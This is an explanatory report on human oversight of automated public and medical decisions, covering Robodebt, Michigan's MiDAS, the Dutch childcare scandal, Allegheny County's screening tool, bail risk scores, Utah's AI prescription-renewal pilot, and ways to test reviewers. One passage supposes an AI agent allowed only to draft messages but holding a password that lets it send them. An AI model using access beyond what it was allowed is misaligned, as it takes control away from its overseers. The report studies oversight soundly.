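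IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Commission as calling the removal of the human element a key factor in the harm. An officer who read the files could have seen that a student had worked for only part of the year. She might also have noticed that the software had counted one job twice because it failed to match two versions of the employer's name. But having an officer handle the case would not have been enough. In 2015 the department ran a manual version of the scheme, in which staff still used the employer's figure to raise a debt if the recipient did not reply, so an officer could follow every instruction and still produce a false debt. She would also have needed the time and authority to ask the employer, as her predecessors had done.

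Lawyers at the Department of Social Services spotted the error before the scheme started. In late 2014, they warned that averaging might be inconsistent with the law, which required actual fortnightly income. A February 2015 memo to two ministers reported the department's view that the plan would need a change in the law. One of the ministers, Scott Morrison, signed it and agreed that officials should develop the plan and consider the necessary changes. But the proposal that later went to Cabinet said that the plan required no new legislation, did not mention averaging, and stated falsely that the way officials assessed income would not change. The lawyers were over the loop, reviewing the rule before it was applied to anyone, but Cabinet approved the scheme on the basis of a proposal that left out their warning.

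Soon after the full rollout, in December 2016 and January 2017, newspapers and social media carried many accounts of demonstrably wrong debts. The Australian Council of Social Service wrote to the minister to explain how averaging caused them, but the government defended the scheme. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated, officials first supplied a new legal opinion in favour of averaging and held back the earlier warning. When the Ombudsman asked directly for earlier advice, they handed it over with an untrue explanation of why it no longer applied.

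The government kept raising debts by averaging alone until November 2019, then settled a class action and cancelled the debts in 2020, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a government summary. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare* reports that about 526,000 people had received debt notices by then. Averaging ended nearly three years after the first wave of press reports, so most of the delay came after people outside the department had identified the error.

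The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended better ways for frontline staff to report problems, a clear way for anyone affected by an automated decision to seek a review, and publication of the rules so that independent experts can examine them. It also suggested a body with the power to audit automated decisions. Establishing who should be held accountable for Robodebt has taken much longer than detecting the error. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), which investigated six people referred by the Royal Commission, appeared eleven years after ministers first received the proposal for the scheme.

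### MiDAS: accusations without an accuser

Michigan's unemployment agency let software accuse people of fraud. According to Bridge Michigan, the software, called MiDAS, was designed to find fraud and to operate without human oversight. It treated conflicts between a claimant's answers and other records as signs of fraud. But fraud requires an intention to deceive, and records can conflict because an employer entered the wrong date or a claimant misread a question.

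A state review found that 93% of the fraud findings it examined were wrong, according to Michigan Public (2016). At that error rate, even a reviewer who decided each case by coin toss would have been useful. Out of 100 accusations, she would clear about 46 or 47 innocent people and let three or four guilty ones go.

The 93% applies only to accusations, so it does not show how MiDAS handled ordinary claims or how much fraud it missed. It was still high enough that Sander Levin, a member of Congress from Michigan, demanded that the state re-examine every fraud case decided by software alone. Bridge Michigan reports that the system flagged 40,000 people with valid claims, many of whom had to pay money back. The state agreed to reforms in 2017 and paid $20 million in 2022 to settle a class action.

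A later audit by the state's Auditor General found errors in the opposite direction. According to Michigan Capitol Confidential, the audit reported that the agency had programmed MiDAS incorrectly and set fraud penalties too low in about half of cases. The agency may have missed up to $840 million as a result. People who are falsely accused complain, hire lawyers and talk to reporters, but those who pay too small a penalty have no reason to. An agency that relies on complaints to find its errors will therefore mostly learn about those that hurt claimants.

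### The Dutch childcare affair: officials who checked the wrong thing

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a model to score parents' applications for a childcare allowance by their risk of error or fraud, and officials examined the high-scoring ones by hand. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that the tax authority had unlawfully used applicants' nationality in this process. Amnesty International later reported that officials did not learn why the model had flagged a family.

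An official could ask the parents for contracts, receipts and proof of payment, and often something was missing. For years, the tax authority and the courts read the law to mean that parents who could not account for a small part of the cost had to repay the whole allowance. For example, a family that received €10,000 for the year and could document all but €200 of its own contribution could owe the full €10,000. The official might be right that €200 was unaccounted for, and would have no reason to override anything.

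Two inferences therefore failed: a risk score did not justify suspecting a particular family, and incomplete paperwork did not show that a family was entitled to nothing. Manual checks did little to correct the first because officials could not see the reasons for the score, and did not correct the second because it was the rule officials were applying. Parents, their lawyers, journalists and a few members of parliament forced the affair into the open. A parliamentary committee reported in December 2020 that the state had done the families an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month.

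In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, an opinion piece about public agencies in the United States, Spatola (2026) argues that time pressure and productivity targets can make it rational for officials to accept what software produces. The Dutch officials also lacked the power to reduce a disproportionate demand, so having more time would not have been enough.

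### Allegheny County: correcting scores that a fault had changed

Call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20, using records on the family's past contact with welfare services, the courts and other agencies. If the predicted risk that a child would have to leave home reached 18, the tool marked the report for mandatory investigation. A worker could still decline to investigate, but only with a supervisor's approval.

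The county later discovered that database queries had returned zeros for facts that were in the records, so some of the tool's inputs were wrong and workers sometimes saw a score that was too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated the scores the tool should have shown and compared them with what workers did. Their data covered 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017 on which workers had a free choice.

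Workers investigated 66% of the reports that the tool labelled mandatory, and 57% of those that had the label only because of the fault. Their corrections were much clearer when scores were too low. When the tool showed a score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of the reports that should have scored higher, compared with about 30% of the others. They investigated reports that should have been labelled mandatory at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

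The investigations suggest that these corrections were sensible. Among investigated reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for the family in more than half of those with an understated score and in 15% of the rest.

These workers did not ignore the tool, although workers who ignored it and judged from the call and the records could have produced the same pattern. Before the tool arrived, these workers investigated 58% of the reports that would have had the mandatory label. Afterwards, the figure was 71%. They seem to have followed the score more when it agreed with what else they knew.

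De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the workers' success. The workers could listen to the caller and look up the original records, which were correct even when the tool's copy was wrong. They had also made these decisions for years without a score. Participants in the heart-sound experiment had almost nothing besides the recording and the software's advice. The county's results may not last if new workers learn the job with the score already on the screen, and the researchers ask whether these workers would need training in reading the raw records.

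The tool did not explain its scores. If it had listed its inputs, a worker might have noticed zeros for a family with a long history, and someone could have fixed the fault. But she might also have trusted the list and stopped opening the original records. Workers instead corrected individual scores, apparently without realising that the errors had a common cause.

These results are a limited measure of how many errors people catch. The displayed score was usually close to the intended one. The intended score was itself only a prediction, so a worker who departed from it was not necessarily wrong. Most reports with an unwarranted mandatory label still led to an investigation, and workers showed no comparable tendency to correct scores that were too high, except among the very highest scores. They may have considered a needless visit a smaller mistake than leaving a child in danger.

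### Judges who overrule a risk score

Unlike Allegheny's workers, who had a fault to correct, bail judges in a mid-Atlantic US city overruled a risk score that was working as intended. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The tool scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. Judges overruled 18% of its recommendations overall, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain.

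Angelova and colleagues test whether these overrides helped by comparing each judge with the software at the judge's own release rate. If a judge releases 83% of defendants, they ask how much misconduct there would have been if the court had instead released the 83% with the lowest risk scores. This keeps a lenient judge from looking inaccurate just because she releases more people.

Judges detained some of those low-scoring defendants, which brings back the problem of selective labels. The researchers get round it by using the near-random assignment of cases to lenient and strict judges. Suppose that judges who released 80% of the low-scoring group saw misconduct in 14% of those they released, while judges who released 90% saw it in 15%. If the trend is linear, releasing the whole group would lead to misconduct in 16%. If a judge released the same share of all defendants as that rule would,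 and 18% of them committed misconduct, the judge did worse than the score by two percentage points.

On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct among people released by 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the score, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges chose their overrides no better than at random. The journal version by Angelova and colleagues gives the same 90% and 10% figures.

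An override log would not have shown which judges were more accurate. The more and less accurate judges overruled the software about equally often, for defendants with similar scores and records. They also had similar years of experience, although the less accurate judges were much more likely to have worked in law enforcement. The two groups differed in how they used facts that the score left out. Judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, so the researchers could read most of what the judges had known.

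The less accurate judges gave too much weight to details like an out-of-state address and too little to warnings that predicted misconduct. After a defendant on release was arrested for a serious violent offence, they detained more low-risk defendants in other cases, with no detectable reduction in misconduct. In a survey, they put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The more accurate judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and the defendant's finances.

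The city could therefore lower misconduct by following the score in every case, but it would lose the contribution of its best judges. Keeping only those judges' overrides would be difficult, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to show reliably which judges are best. The city could instead teach all judges which facts deserve attention, as Angelova and colleagues suggest, then check whether their decisions improve. In the Dane County trial, however, replacing the judge with the score would have made decisions less accurate, so another court would have to compare its own judges with the score.

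Agreement with the software is also hard to interpret. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail decisions where some judges received recommendations and others did not. A recommendation of leniency raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright attributes this to judges being able to put part of the blame for a mistake on the tool. A judge who follows a recommendation may therefore have learned something about the defendant, or may only feel safer doing what she already wanted to do.

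### What approval and override rates can tell

Override rates were a poor guide to quality in the cases where researchers also judged the overrides themselves. The rates are easy to collect, and organisations sometimes offer them as proof that reviewers are paying attention.

| Software's output | How often people departed from it | Quality of the departures |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory investigation, Allegheny | 34% | More frequent when the label was wrong |
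| Recommendation to detain or release, bail judges | 18% | Worse than the score for about 90% of judges |
| Red alert, Kenyan clinics | 80%, at least in part | Doctors who read the records considered most unjustified |

A very high approval rate is just as ambiguous. Suppose a reviewer approves 99 of every 100 outputs. If the software is right 99% of the time, she may be catching every error, but if it is right 80% of the time, she is catching at most one error in 20. An organisation cannot tell which is the case until somebody works out the right answers for a sample of the cases she approved.

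Health insurers in the United States make a huge number of such decisions, and the public figures mostly concern appeals. Stanford HAI's *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance* cites a study of Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans for older Americans, in which nearly 82% of appeals against denials succeeded. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* reports that insurers upheld 66% of appealed denials in plans bought on public marketplaces, so about 34% of those appeals succeeded.

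Neither figure is an error rate for all denials. In the marketplace plans, people appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims, so 10,000 denials would lead to at most 100 appeals and about 34 reversals. Even if every appeal was decided correctly, the error rate for all denials could be anywhere from 0.3% to 99.3%, because the other 9,900 might all have been correct or all wrong. Insurers also decide the first appeal. When they upheld a denial, customers took it to an outside reviewer only 4% of the time, and KFF could not calculate how often those reviewers agreed with the insurer because the data leave out small numbers.

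The figures also do not show who or what made the original mistake. Stanford HAI describes evidence of many erroneous denials by human reviewers and by older algorithms without AI. It proposes automating the approval of requests that clearly qualify, since insurers approve most requests already. An insurer could reasonably test automated approvals on weaker evidence than it would need to test automated denials, because a mistaken approval costs the insurer money, while a mistaken denial can leave a patient without treatment.

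Records that might show what reviewers do are now the subject of lawsuits. In Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, patients' representatives claim that the insurer used an algorithm called nH Predict to deny rehabilitation care. They point to plan documents stating that clinicians would make coverage decisions (Chipman and Graham, 2026, *AI in insurance coverage decisions*). The court has not decided whether the claims are true, but it ordered UnitedHealth to hand over tens of thousands of documents by 29 April 2026 (Hilton, 2026, *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*).

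If the records showed that clinicians almost always followed the algorithm, the patients could argue that the insurer had broken its promise, even if the algorithm was accurate. A high rate of agreement would not show that the denials were medically wrong, because clinicians and a good algorithm should agree most of the time. To show that, someone would still have to examine the patients' files.

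Medicare faces similar questions about WISeR, a programme that uses AI in reviewing requests for certain treatments. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, requested records on the programme in late January 2026 and sued after what it says was no response. The law firm Crowell & Moring writes in *WISeR Under Scrutiny* that the open question is whether and how human reviewers check the AI.

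### Failures without a denominator

Robodebt, MiDAS and the Dutch affair became known because they went badly wrong. Software that calculates benefits correctly does not prompt a public inquiry. These cases are therefore good evidence of how a pipeline can fail and which warnings people ignored, but they cannot show how often similar systems work. Three scandals would mean a failure rate of 30% if ten agencies used such software, but 0.3% if a thousand did.

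Cases where people quietly correct a system's errors are even harder to count. Outsiders know about the Allegheny fault because the county was open about it. De-Arteaga and colleagues remark that technical problems of this kind are common but rarely disclosed so openly. An agency may keep no record of the faulty scores its workers correct and may never discover the ones they don't.

Case reports also rarely compare the same decisions with and without human review. Before Robodebt, compliance officers handled about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the strongest signs of overpayment. A low rate of false debts among these files would partly reflect that choice, and would not show how many false debts the officers would have prevented among the 866,857 discrepancies that the scheme first set out to pursue. Examining that many files would have required a much larger staff, so the realistic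 alternative was probably to pursue far fewer people.

Angelova and colleagues could estimate what would have happened without the judges' overrides only because the court assigned cases almost at random. When they didn't use the random assignment and assumed first the best and then the worst about every detained defendant, the share of judges who did worse than the software could have been anything from 0% to 98%. Most offices could make similar estimates if they assigned cases to reviewers by lottery and recorded each reviewer's decision and what happened afterwards.

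## How oversight is staged in working procedures

An agency that wants to avoid another Robodebt has to decide in advance which of its software's outputs a person will check. Written procedures may require people to check outputs at fixed steps, review cases where the software's confidence is low, make the decisions that could do the most harm, or check everything until the software has a good record. Most procedures combine several of these requirements.

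### By step: the gates in a review pipeline

A fixed gate stops every job at the same point, regardless of the software's confidence score. Lin and Yeh built five gates into meta-pipe, their ten-stage pipeline for systematic reviews. A team reviewing steroids for COVID-19, for example, would first define which patients, treatments, comparisons and outcomes count. After the software screened the search results, the team would settle the disagreements. They would then confirm whether the analysis should compare two treatments or be a network analysis, which compares several at once, including pairs that no trial tested against each other. Near the end, they would decide how certain the evidence is, starting from the software's suggested ratings, and what the results mean for patients.

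In the paper's text, the last gate is interpretation, but in its table of stages, the last gate is a review of extracted data that the software has flagged. Lin and Yeh also require an expert to revise the search strategy and a person to review the bias ratings, but they don't count either as a gate. A team using meta-pipe could therefore have people checking at eight points.

The screening gate is weaker than it sounds because the same model screens every abstract twice, and a person reviews only those on which the two passes disagree. Suppose each pass keeps 50 of 1,000 abstracts, and 40 of these are the same. The person reviews 20 abstracts, and the 940 that both passes rejected are excluded without human review. If the model misreads a trial the same way twice, the person never sees it. The pipeline also requires the passes to score at least 0.60 on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement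 on which 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The passes in this example score 0.79. They would still score 0.60 if only 31 of the 50 abstracts were the same, so a model can meet the standard even when its second pass rejects more than a third of the abstracts its first pass kept.

Extraction has a similar gap. The software checks whether numbers fall within a sensible range and are consistent with each other, and people review the ones it flags. But Lin and Yeh list mistakes that these checks could easily miss because the wrong figure would still look plausible. Examples include copying a figure from the wrong table and confusing the results for everyone assigned to a treatment with the results for those who took it as planned.

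Lin and Yeh describe their gates as "trust-building mechanisms" for new questions, where no finished review exists for comparison. They leave open whether human oversight improves or degrades the results, partly because otto-SR's tests suggest that full automation can outperform people at individual tasks.

The gates for scope and interpretation involve value judgements, so they can be worthwhile even if they don't improve accuracy. The gates for screening and extraction are worthwhile only if they do, and they would do harm if they made readers trust a review more without removing errors. Lin and Yeh are preparing a study that reproduces published Cochrane reviews. Running each review with and without a given gate would show which gates help.

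The organisations that publish many of these reviews let review authors decide where to place checks. *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel‐Storr and colleagues, 2025) sets out the joint position of Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. Review authors may use AI, with human oversight, if they can show that it does not compromise the review's rigour, and they remain responsible for the result. They must report any AI that makes or suggests a judgement, such as whether a study qualifies or how certain the evidence is. They should give the tool's version, the date of use, evidence that it works, and any steps they took to verify its output. They generally don't need to mention AI that only corrects spelling.

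The statement supports the aims of RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis). According to Cochrane, the June 2025 edition of RAISE has three parts, covering the duties of each role, how to build and evaluate tools, and how to choose and use them. Version 2.1 was in development in September 2025. Nine of the statement's thirteen authors also wrote RAISE, so the statement is not an independent endorsement.

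Authors still have to decide how much checking is enough. The statement sets no minimum number of outputs to check, and Cochrane acknowledged in 2025 that there was no consensus on how accurate AI in a review should be. A team could meet the oversight requirement by reading every output or by glancing at a few, though readers could tell which it had done if it reported its checks honestly.

Flemyng and colleagues also suggest using AI to check people. In rapid reviews, one person often screens the abstracts alone, with an estimated 13% risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study. An AI could be a second screener. If the team kept every paper that either the person or the AI selected, adding the AI could reduce the number of missed studies but not increase it, though the team would have more papers to read.

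### By confidence: what the reviewer sees

Routing by confidence suits a company that processes thousands of invoices and bank statements, most of them easy to read. After setting a threshold, the company still has to decide what to show the reviewer. In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) proposes an "evidence packet" for each item.

A bank statement might show a payroll payment as "(480,000.00)", where the brackets mean that money left the account. The packet would contain a picture of that part of the page, the exact characters, the signed amount the software derived from them, the column heading, the software's confidence, and the result of an arithmetic check. The balance was 2,610,250 before the payment and 2,130,250 after it. If the software had ignored the brackets and recorded a receipt, the check would fail because the balance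 should have risen to 3,090,250. The reviewer could then see that the software read the digits correctly but misinterpreted the brackets.

Keeping the original characters separate from the software's interpretation also helps reviewers catch misread numbers. In much of Europe, "1.250,00 EUR" means one thousand two hundred and fifty euros. If the packet showed only the software's reading, 1.25, the reviewer would have no reason to suspect a misplaced decimal point.

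Arithmetic checks can miss a number copied from the wrong column. In one of Lonkar's examples, a supplier's invoice for 24,780 led to a payment of 24,280 after a deduction of 500. If software recorded 24,280 as the invoice total, the reviewer would have to see which column the number came from to notice the mistake.

Lonkar also argues against letting good results on unimportant text offset errors in amounts, dates or account numbers. Each critical field should therefore pass its own test, and the test should allow for luck. If the true error rate is p, the chance of getting n cases in a row right is (1 − p)^n, which is about 5% for 100 cases and an error rate of 3%. So a company that finds no errors in 100 invoices can be reasonably confident only that the rate is below about 3%.

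Lonkar's routing rule also accounts for reviewers' limited time. If software flags 300 invoices on a day when staff can check 200, the procedure has to specify what happens to the other 100. Paying them automatically would skip the review for cases that the software had flagged.

Lonkar's framework is theoretical, and he reports no test of whether reviewers with these packets catch more errors. The idea fits the evidence that people do better when they can verify an output than when they only read an explanation of it. But even a good packet can't help with errors the software makes with high confidence, because those don't reach a reviewer.

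### By consequence: what the machine may decide alone

Some procedures let software grant a request but allow only a person to refuse it. A benefits office might have software approve 700 of 1,000 claims and pass the other 300 to caseworkers. No claimant would then lose money through a software error alone, as happened to people in Michigan. Some health insurance laws apply a similar rule to refusals of treatment.

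The rule can fail if caseworkers notice that they receive only claims the software would not approve, because they may take a claim's arrival as advice to refuse it. The office could mix in 50 unmarked claims that the software would have approved. If caseworkers refused many of them, either the software was too generous or the caseworkers were too strict, and an independent review of the files could settle which. The mixed-in claims would also help the office check approvals, where complaints rarely reveal mistakes.

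Wrongly approving a request can be at least as harmful as wrongly refusing it. In January 2026, Utah agreed to let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions in a pilot covering 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). A wrong refusal can interrupt a patient's treatment, but a wrong renewal can keep her on a drug that has become dangerous because her kidneys are failing.

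In Utah, Doctronic's AI can only renew existing prescriptions, for 30, 60 or 90 days, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). It may not handle controlled substances, start a new drug or change a treatment plan. It must pass cases to a physician if they are complex, fall outside the guidelines or contain conflicting information. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician's review.

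The AI can also turn a patient away, at least at first. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports that if the chatbot finds a prescription ineligible, the patient can get a code for a free video consultation with a doctor. This is weaker protection than a rule that only a person may refuse a prescription, because the patient has to use the code to reach the doctor. Utah could measure how much weaker by following up with patients who never use it.

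Drug development offers a more general way to rank consequences. Companies use AI agents to help choose hospitals for a trial or work out why a trial is recruiting too few patients. *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for validating such agents. It rates each use by how much the software can do on its own, whether people can undo the result, whether they can trace how it arose, and how it could affect patients. The ratings determine how much testing and monitoring the use needs.

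Under VITAL, a company should rate the risk before it counts human review as a safeguard. Otherwise it could assume that a reviewer makes the system safe and use that assumption to justify less testing, without ever finding out whether the assumption is true. The company should consider both what the software's instructions allow and what it could do if its controls failed. For example, an agent that is only allowed to draft messages to hospitals, but holds a password that lets it send them, should be rated as an agent that sends messages.

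### By track record: Utah's prescription renewals

People can also start with close supervision and reduce it as results come in. A cautious sequence begins with shadow running, continues with a person approving every case, and ends with checks on a sample. Utah's pilot started at the second stage. Before launch, Doctronic had compared its AI's recommendations with doctors' decisions and reported that they matched in more than 99% of cases, according to Axios.

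The Department of Commerce describes three phases.

| Phase | Physician's role | If the AI wrongly renews a drug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy | The physician can stop it in time |
| 2 | Reviews every renewal soon after the AI issues it | The patient may already have the drug, but the physician can contact her |
| 3 | Reviews a random sample | Usually no physician sees it |

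The second phase is reasonable if the harm develops slowly. A physician who notices the next day that a patient no longer needs a cholesterol drug can correct the mistake with little damage. The next day would be too late if a single dose could cause a severe allergic reaction.

Published accounts give the number 250 for the first phase but differ on what was counted. Healthesystems and Stanford Law School refer to the first 250 patients, and Healthesystems also reports another 1,000 patients for the second phase. Drug Topics (2026) refers to the first 250 requests. Fortune (2026) reports 250 renewals for each category of medication, and Axios also describes a separate count for each group of drugs.

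Whether physicians review 250 cases in total or 250 in each drug category matters for safety. If they found no serious errors in 250 cases, the error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. If those cases were spread evenly over ten categories, each would have only 25, and the error rate in a category with no serious errors could still be as high as 11%. The AI might renew blood-pressure drugs reliably but make mistakes with antidepressants that 25 cases did not reveal. With 250 cases in each category, the 1.2% limit would apply to each. Fortune reports that tens of thousands of patients could use the system in its first year, so even a 1% error rate could affect hundreds of people.

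The first results came from physicians who work for Doctronic. According to TechTarget, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals in a small sample from the first five months. At those rates, the AI would recommend 720 renewals for every 1,000 requests, and physicians would disagree with about 65 of those recommendations. If physicians sampled 10% of renewals in the third phase, about 58 of those 65 would go out without a physician seeing them.

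Some of those 58 might be harmless. A physician may object because she wanted a blood test first, even though the drug is safe to continue. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months into the pilot, says that Doctronic analyzed the disagreements and rated them from no risk to "minor-to-moderate risk". By then, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the office.

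Agreement can also hide errors, because physicians may accept a wrong recommendation. To find these errors, another physician would have to decide some of the same cases without seeing the recommendation. According to Fierce Healthcare, the state has begun an independent review, which partly answers Stanford Law School's earlier criticism that no independent evaluation was planned.

An independent reviewer also needs an independent source of facts. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examines whether the pilot should require access to the health record from the patient's usual provider. A physician who reads only what the patient told the chatbot cannot discover a drug that the patient forgot to mention.

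In an April letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards and called for the pilot's immediate suspension. According to the Department of Commerce, 11 of the board's 14 members signed the letter. The department refused because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That review addresses the objection for the first phase, but the board was concerned that the AI would eventually renew prescriptions without enough clinical oversight. The department invited the board to examine the pilot's data as they became available. After the five-month results, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in its first phase.

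Utah had to waive legal requirements to run the pilot, and the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled it does not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). This leaves most of the supervision to the state. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires monthly reports with separate rates of agreement for renewals and refusals, along with complaints and any harm Doctronic learns of. The agreement becomes void if the company fails to meet its obligations and cannot offer an adequate plan to fix the problem. The office can end it at any time for any reason.

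The department's letter requires consistent safety before the pilot moves forward and reserves the state's right to modify or cancel it. These powers are strong, but the letter specifies no error rate or event that would automatically return the AI to full review. Without such a trigger, officials would have to decide under pressure whether a bad month was serious enough to slow down a popular service.

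Suppose physicians check a random 200 renewals a month, and serious errors normally occur in 0.5% of renewals, or about one per sample. A simple trigger could restore full review after any month with four or more serious errors in the sample. At the normal error rate, this would happen by chance in about 2% of months. If the error rate rose to 3%, it would happen in about 85% of months. A single case of severe harm could also restore full review, without waiting for the monthly count.

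A new version of the model should also return the system to an earlier stage, since its track record comes from the old version. Software can enforce this. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, describe pipelines that automatically block an update if it misses a safety threshold or lacks the required records. A new use needs a new track record too. Doctronic's founders told Fortune that they hope to add some new prescriptions, such as antibiotics. Good results on renewals would be weak evidence of how well the system handles new prescriptions, because a doctor has already diagnosed a patient who asks for a renewal.

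The later phases also weaken accountability. Drug Topics reports that a Doctronic physician will remain the named prescriber even when the AI decides independently. In the third phase, that physician may never have seen the case. Stanford Law School notes that Doctronic's terms of service disclaim liability for the system, but Drug Topics reports that the company has acknowledged that it and its physicians are liable. The draft agreement preserves patients' right to seek legal remedies, so a patient may be able to obtain compensation. However, a physician who never saw the case could not explain to the patient why the drug was prescribed.

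### Testing the oversight itself

All four ways of placing checks assume that reviewers work as intended. The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), an analysis of human oversight and the source of several earlier examples, describes assumptions of this kind that have proved wrong. The table lists five of them, with the EDPS's examples and a test that an organisation could run for each.

| Mistaken assumption | The EDPS's example | Possible test |
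|---|---|---|
| Reviewers have a workable way to overrule the software | In Poland, some managers discouraged or banned overrides of a system that profiled job seekers | Ask reviewers privately what happened after their last override |
| Reviewers are ready to step in | The safety driver of an Uber self-driving car was reportedly watching television on her phone when it killed a pedestrian in 2018 | Plant errors without warning, including late in a shift |
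| Explanations reveal mistakes | Among 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, wrong advice with simple explanations lowered accuracy | Plant wrong advice with a convincing explanation |
| Reviewers know what to do | Basque judges and police often lacked the training to interpret a risk score for partner violence | Give reviewers old cases and ask them what they would do with the score |
| Reviewers can make up for poor software | Many doctors lacked the time or tools to challenge unsafe suggestions from IBM's Watson for Oncology | Measure the software's errors before adding a reviewer |

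The EDPS also quotes the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that monitoring automation can be an impossible task, because engineers install a computer that does a job better than the operator and then ask the operator to check that it does the job well. Her argument is strongest where the reviewer has to follow the computer's work as it happens. It applies less to a pharmacist, who can notice that a patient is allergic to a drug without repeating the program's calculations.

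Planted errors, also called seeded errors, are the most direct way to measure the catch rate. The most realistic ones are the software's earlier mistakes that an expert has since corrected, put back into the queue in their original form. If reviewers correct 30 of 50, the estimated catch rate is 60%, with an uncertainty range from about 46% to 72%. At the same catch rate, 200 planted errors would narrow the range to between 53% and 67%. A small office may need months of results to distinguish a reviewer's skill from luck.

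The test errors also have to be introduced at the right step. Changing a number in a data table shows whether a reviewer checks numbers, but testing whether she would notice a missing trial requires removing one from the search results.

Seeding does not show how often reviewers make correct outputs wrong, so an organisation needs to count those cases separately. Lonkar proposes recording whether a reviewer corrected a machine error, accepted one, needlessly changed a correct output, or passed an unclear case to someone else. In this invented example, an expert has worked out the right answers for 1,000 invoices without seeing the reviewer's decisions.

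| | Software wrong | Software right |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer corrected it | 26 | – |
| Reviewer accepted it | 10 | 939 |
| Reviewer changed a correct output | – | 12 |
| Reviewer passed it on | 4 | 9 |
| Total | 40 | 960 |

The reviewer caught 65% of the errors herself and wrongly changed 1.25% of the correct outputs. Her review left 22 errors, plus any mistakes by the colleague who handled the 13 unclear cases.

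The time spent on each case can reveal that a reviewer is not really checking. If she approves a ten-page file in eight seconds, she has not read it. A fast review is not always careless, however. The EDPS notes that confirming that a photograph shows someone driving takes less time than deciding whether it shows an offence. An organisation can find out how much time a proper review needs by planting errors and comparing the share that reviewers catch at different speeds. It can then limit the number of cases per shift to allow that time.

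Even a fast and skilled reviewer needs the authority to act. The EDPS lists this authority as a condition for effective oversight, along with intentions that fit the role, which are harder to test. It cites experiments by the European Commission's research centre in which 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending were no more likely to follow a fair system's recommendations than an unfair one's. They tended to put their company's interests first, so an employer that wants reviewers to catch discrimination has to make clear that they will not be penalised for doing so.

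Organizations should test separately whether staff will use their authority to stop the whole system. A hospital could put the same fault, such as a missing allergy list, in the records of 20 simulated patients and time how long staff take to halt the pipeline. Reviewers may correct all 20 orders and never report the common cause, much as the call workers in Allegheny County corrected individual scores while the fault continued. In that case, the hospital would know that its reviewers protect the patients they see and that it needs someone else to look for patterns.

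Burugupalli and colleagues treat human review as one part of the workflow to validate, along with the searches, tools and hand-offs between agents that come before it. In one of their examples, an agent chooses hospitals for a drug trial. One component reads the trial's requirements correctly and another finds accurate recruitment records, but the hand-off omits how many patients each hospital can currently take. The final ranking looks sensible, and a reviewer who sees only the ranking would probably approve it. A tester could remove the capacity figures and see whether the reviewer asks for them.

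VITAL draws on 113 sources and interviews with 18 specialists. Its developers, most of whom work for AstraZeneca, NVIDIA or IQVIA, applied it to four kinds of work, but they say it still needs testing by other assessors to see whether they reach the same ratings. Nirujan and colleagues found a similar lack of testing when they reviewed 44 studies of controls for machine learning in use, such as approval gates and audit records. Many of the studies proposed a design or prototype, but fewer tested one under realistic conditions. An organisation with enough cases could run such a test itself by randomly assigning cases to two review procedures and having experts count the errors that remain under each.

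## How the need for oversight differs between domains

A review procedure that works well in one field may be wasteful or useless in another. A court cannot give back a month in jail the way a bank can refund a mistaken payment. Six properties of a decision explain much of the difference: how soon errors show, whether anyone can undo them, how easily a person can check an output, how much relevant information goes unrecorded, how many cases there are, and whether the person affected can demand reasons from a human. Laws and regulators' guidance give some evidence of how much weight lawmakers put on each.

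### Six properties of a decision

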